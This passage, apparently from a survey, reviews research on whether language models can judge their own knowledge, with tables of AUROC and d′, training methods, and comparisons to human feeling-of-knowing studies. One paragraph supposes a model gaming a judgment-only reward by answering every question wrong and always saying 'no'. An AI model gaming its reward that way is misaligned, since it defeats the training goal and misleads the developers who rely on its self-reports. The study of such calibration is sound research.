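A model's judgment about what it can recall can also go out of date. If developers train it on new facts, including the year of the moss, it may answer correctly but still give "no" a high probability when asked whether it knows the year.

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained each of seven models on trivia answers, then on yes/no judgments of whether it could answer. The table gives the AUROC of J on new trivia questions, with J collected before the model answers.

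| Model | Accuracy before and after learning facts | AUROC before | After learning facts | After judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
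| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Learning facts lowered AUROC in six of the seven models. The drop was largest in the 3-billion-parameter model and no more than 0.042 in the other five. The benefit of judgment training was more consistent than this decline, and the models kept most of the accuracy they had gained from learning facts. In a separate test, however, two Llama 2 models stayed at chance after the same kind of training.

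Heavier training on facts did more damage. In the study's main experiment, it harmed both the 7-billion-parameter model's judgment, with AUROC falling from 0.69 to 0.52, and its recall, with accuracy on new questions falling from 67% to 55%. Fu and colleagues then tried a gentler method that corrected only the wrong words in the model's own answers. Accuracy on new questions held steady, but AUROC still dropped to 0.60. Judgment training brought it back up to 0.77.

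The benefit of one round of judgment training may not last. Over three updates, a judgment component that the researchers trained once and froze declined from 0.80 to 0.75, while one they retrained each time stayed near 0.80. A developer who relies on such judgments would need to check them after every update, even if the model's answers have improved.

### Whether reasoning helps the judgment

A reasoning model could consider the question before judging whether it can answer. Fu and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems. They had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write a solution, cut the solution off at various points, and asked the model, "Can you solve this problem correctly?" As they included more of the solution, J moved toward 0 or 1 and its AUROC rose.

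That curve measures how well J at each point predicts the model's own final "yes" or "no", not whether the solution is right. A model that grew steadily more confident in wrong solutions could produce the same rising curve. The experiment resembles forced answering, except that it tracks when the model settles on a judgment about itself.

A second test, using a version of the model trained to judge, does appear to compare right solutions with wrong ones. On 440 mathematics problems, its judgments had an AUROC of 0.60 from the question alone, 0.67 with half the reasoning and 0.91 with all of it. Most of the gain came in the last quarter of the reasoning, when the model could increasingly check a nearly finished solution. This is useful for grading, but the judgments were only slightly better halfway through than at the start. Differences in problem difficulty may also contribute to these figures.

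Fu and colleagues' full method is closer to the moss question. They trained the model to write a short trace about a trivia question, judge whether it could answer, and then either answer or explain why it could not. The reward was +2 for a "yes" followed by a right answer, +0.5 for a justified "no", and −2 for a "yes" followed by a wrong answer on a question it was not expected to get right. AUROC on new questions rose from 0.77 to 0.81, but the model still judged that it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong. The trace may not have caused the gain, since this stage also added training. Nobody tested whether the model had already committed to an answer before it judged.

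The other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Podolak and Verma's model gave much more informative confidence ratings on factual questions after a reasoning trace than without one. But Liu and colleagues cite a study by Sha and colleagues in which long traces improved answers but worsened self-assessment. Training smaller models on a large model's traces also worsened their self-assessment. All of Sha and colleagues' tasks involved manipulating digits, where any step can introduce an error, so the harm may not extend to recall.

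The survey also describes work by Barkan and colleagues, who found that leading models could predict their success on a task better than chance, but that reasoning models were no better at it than others. This need not conflict with Podolak and Verma, because a trace could give a model alternatives to weigh when it rates an answer, even if training in reasoning gives it no particular advantage in predicting success beforehand.

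### Training a model to judge its own knowledge

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put each TriviaQA question to a model in one conversation and asked in another whether it knew the answer. The separation prevents the model from defending an answer it has just given. They measured discrimination with

d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong)

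where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that "yes" is equally common for right and wrong answers. The shares below follow from their published percentages.

| Model | "Yes" when its answer was right | "Yes" when its answer was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
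| Qwen2.5-3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini correctly predicted whether it would recall the answer on 91% of questions, the highest rate among the three commercial models. Always replying "yes" would have been right on 93%, because Gemini answered 93% of the questions correctly. Withholding its answer whenever it replied "no" would still have let through 88% of its errors.

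The training method adds random noise to the model's parameters to make many slightly different versions. Each version answers trivia questions and, separately, judges whether it knows the answers. For each question, it earns one point if its answer is right and another if its judgment matches the result, meaning "yes" for a right answer or "no" for a wrong one. The researchers then shift the original model toward the versions that scored well, and repeat the process. If they had rewarded only the judgments, a model could have scored perfectly by answering every question wrong and always judging "no".

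After training, the AUROC of the yes/no judgment reached about 0.75 in Qwen models of three sizes, up from 0.60 in the 3-billion-parameter model. The improvement carried over to a prompt that Park and colleagues had not used in training, which allowed the model to reply "I don't know". With that prompt, the share of questions that the 3-billion-parameter model either answered correctly or rightly declined rose from 60% to 78%.

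To rule out cue familiarity, the researchers also taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about invented events. Its accuracy on questions about them rose from 1% to 52%, but its d′ was only 0.20. Training it to judge its knowledge of ordinary trivia raised d′ on the invented facts to 0.65. The model had never practiced judging its knowledge of those facts, so it had learned something more general than a list of questions to accept.

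This does not fully rule out familiarity. The model encountered the names in the invented facts while learning them, so a question with familiar names would more often be one it could answer. Schwartz and Metcalfe separated familiarity from knowledge of the answer in people by making cues familiar without teaching the answers. The same control would work here if the model were given text about some invented events that left out the fact the question asks for.

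### Models and people compared

Asking a model a yes/no question about its recall before it answers is most like Reder's speeded choice, in which people decide whether they know an answer before they have had time to find it. In most feeling-of-knowing experiments, the person has already tried and failed to recall the answer, and can use whatever came to mind. A model judging in a new conversation has no failed attempt to use unless the researcher shows it one.

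People and models seem more similar in what they base these judgments on. Fu and colleagues took 1,149 trivia questions that their trained model got wrong in all 16 attempts. J averaged 0.41 on questions where the wrong answers varied and 0.81 where the model nearly always gave the same wrong answer. People who mistakenly think of Sydney are similarly sure that they know Australia's capital. The overall correlation between consistency and J was a modest 0.24, so consistency was only one influence.

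They also placed short texts before the question. False sentences on a related subject raised J from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell from 40.8% to 39.7%. Koriat found the same pattern with wrong letters, which strengthened people's feeling of knowing without helping them. Unrelated words lowered J from 0.60 to 0.18, although accuracy rose slightly. This drop has no obvious counterpart in the human experiments, and the model may have treated the words as material it was supposed to answer from.

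Simple measures of difficulty are also better predictors than either kind of judgment. In Nelson and colleagues' study, how often other people recalled an answer predicted recognition better than a student's own feeling did. In *Knowing Without Naming*, other models' failures were a better predictor than any signal from the model itself. Among questions of similar difficulty, the students' feelings still predicted recognition, but *Knowing Without Naming* did not show the same for the models.

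Accuracy is harder to compare because the students and the models judged different sets of questions. The students, whose AUROC on general knowledge was 0.64, judged only questions whose answers they had failed to recall. A trained model reached 0.75, but the models judged every question, including easy ones. When Koriat's students also judged questions they had answered, gamma was 0.69 on ordinary questions, which allows an AUROC of up to 0.85. Park and colleagues state that their trained models remain below human standards. This may be true, but they did not test people on the same questions.

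The fairer comparison uses only the failures and tests whether the judgment predicts recognition. The models' ratings predicted it no better than chance, while the probability of "yes" did better than chance in some of the English tests. People score between 0.55 and 0.64 on general knowledge. The gap between people and models is small, and the models' results had much less variation to predict, since the models recognized most of the words they had failed to name.

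People typically err by feeling that they know something because the question is familiar or a wrong answer comes easily. The commercial models also overestimated what they knew, claiming to know most of the answers they got wrong. Small untrained models often underestimated what they knew. Llama 3.2 3B answered 54% of the trivia questions correctly but claimed to know only 15% of the answers. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Cash and colleagues, which found that people adjust their confidence after seeing how they did on a task, while models have trouble doing so.
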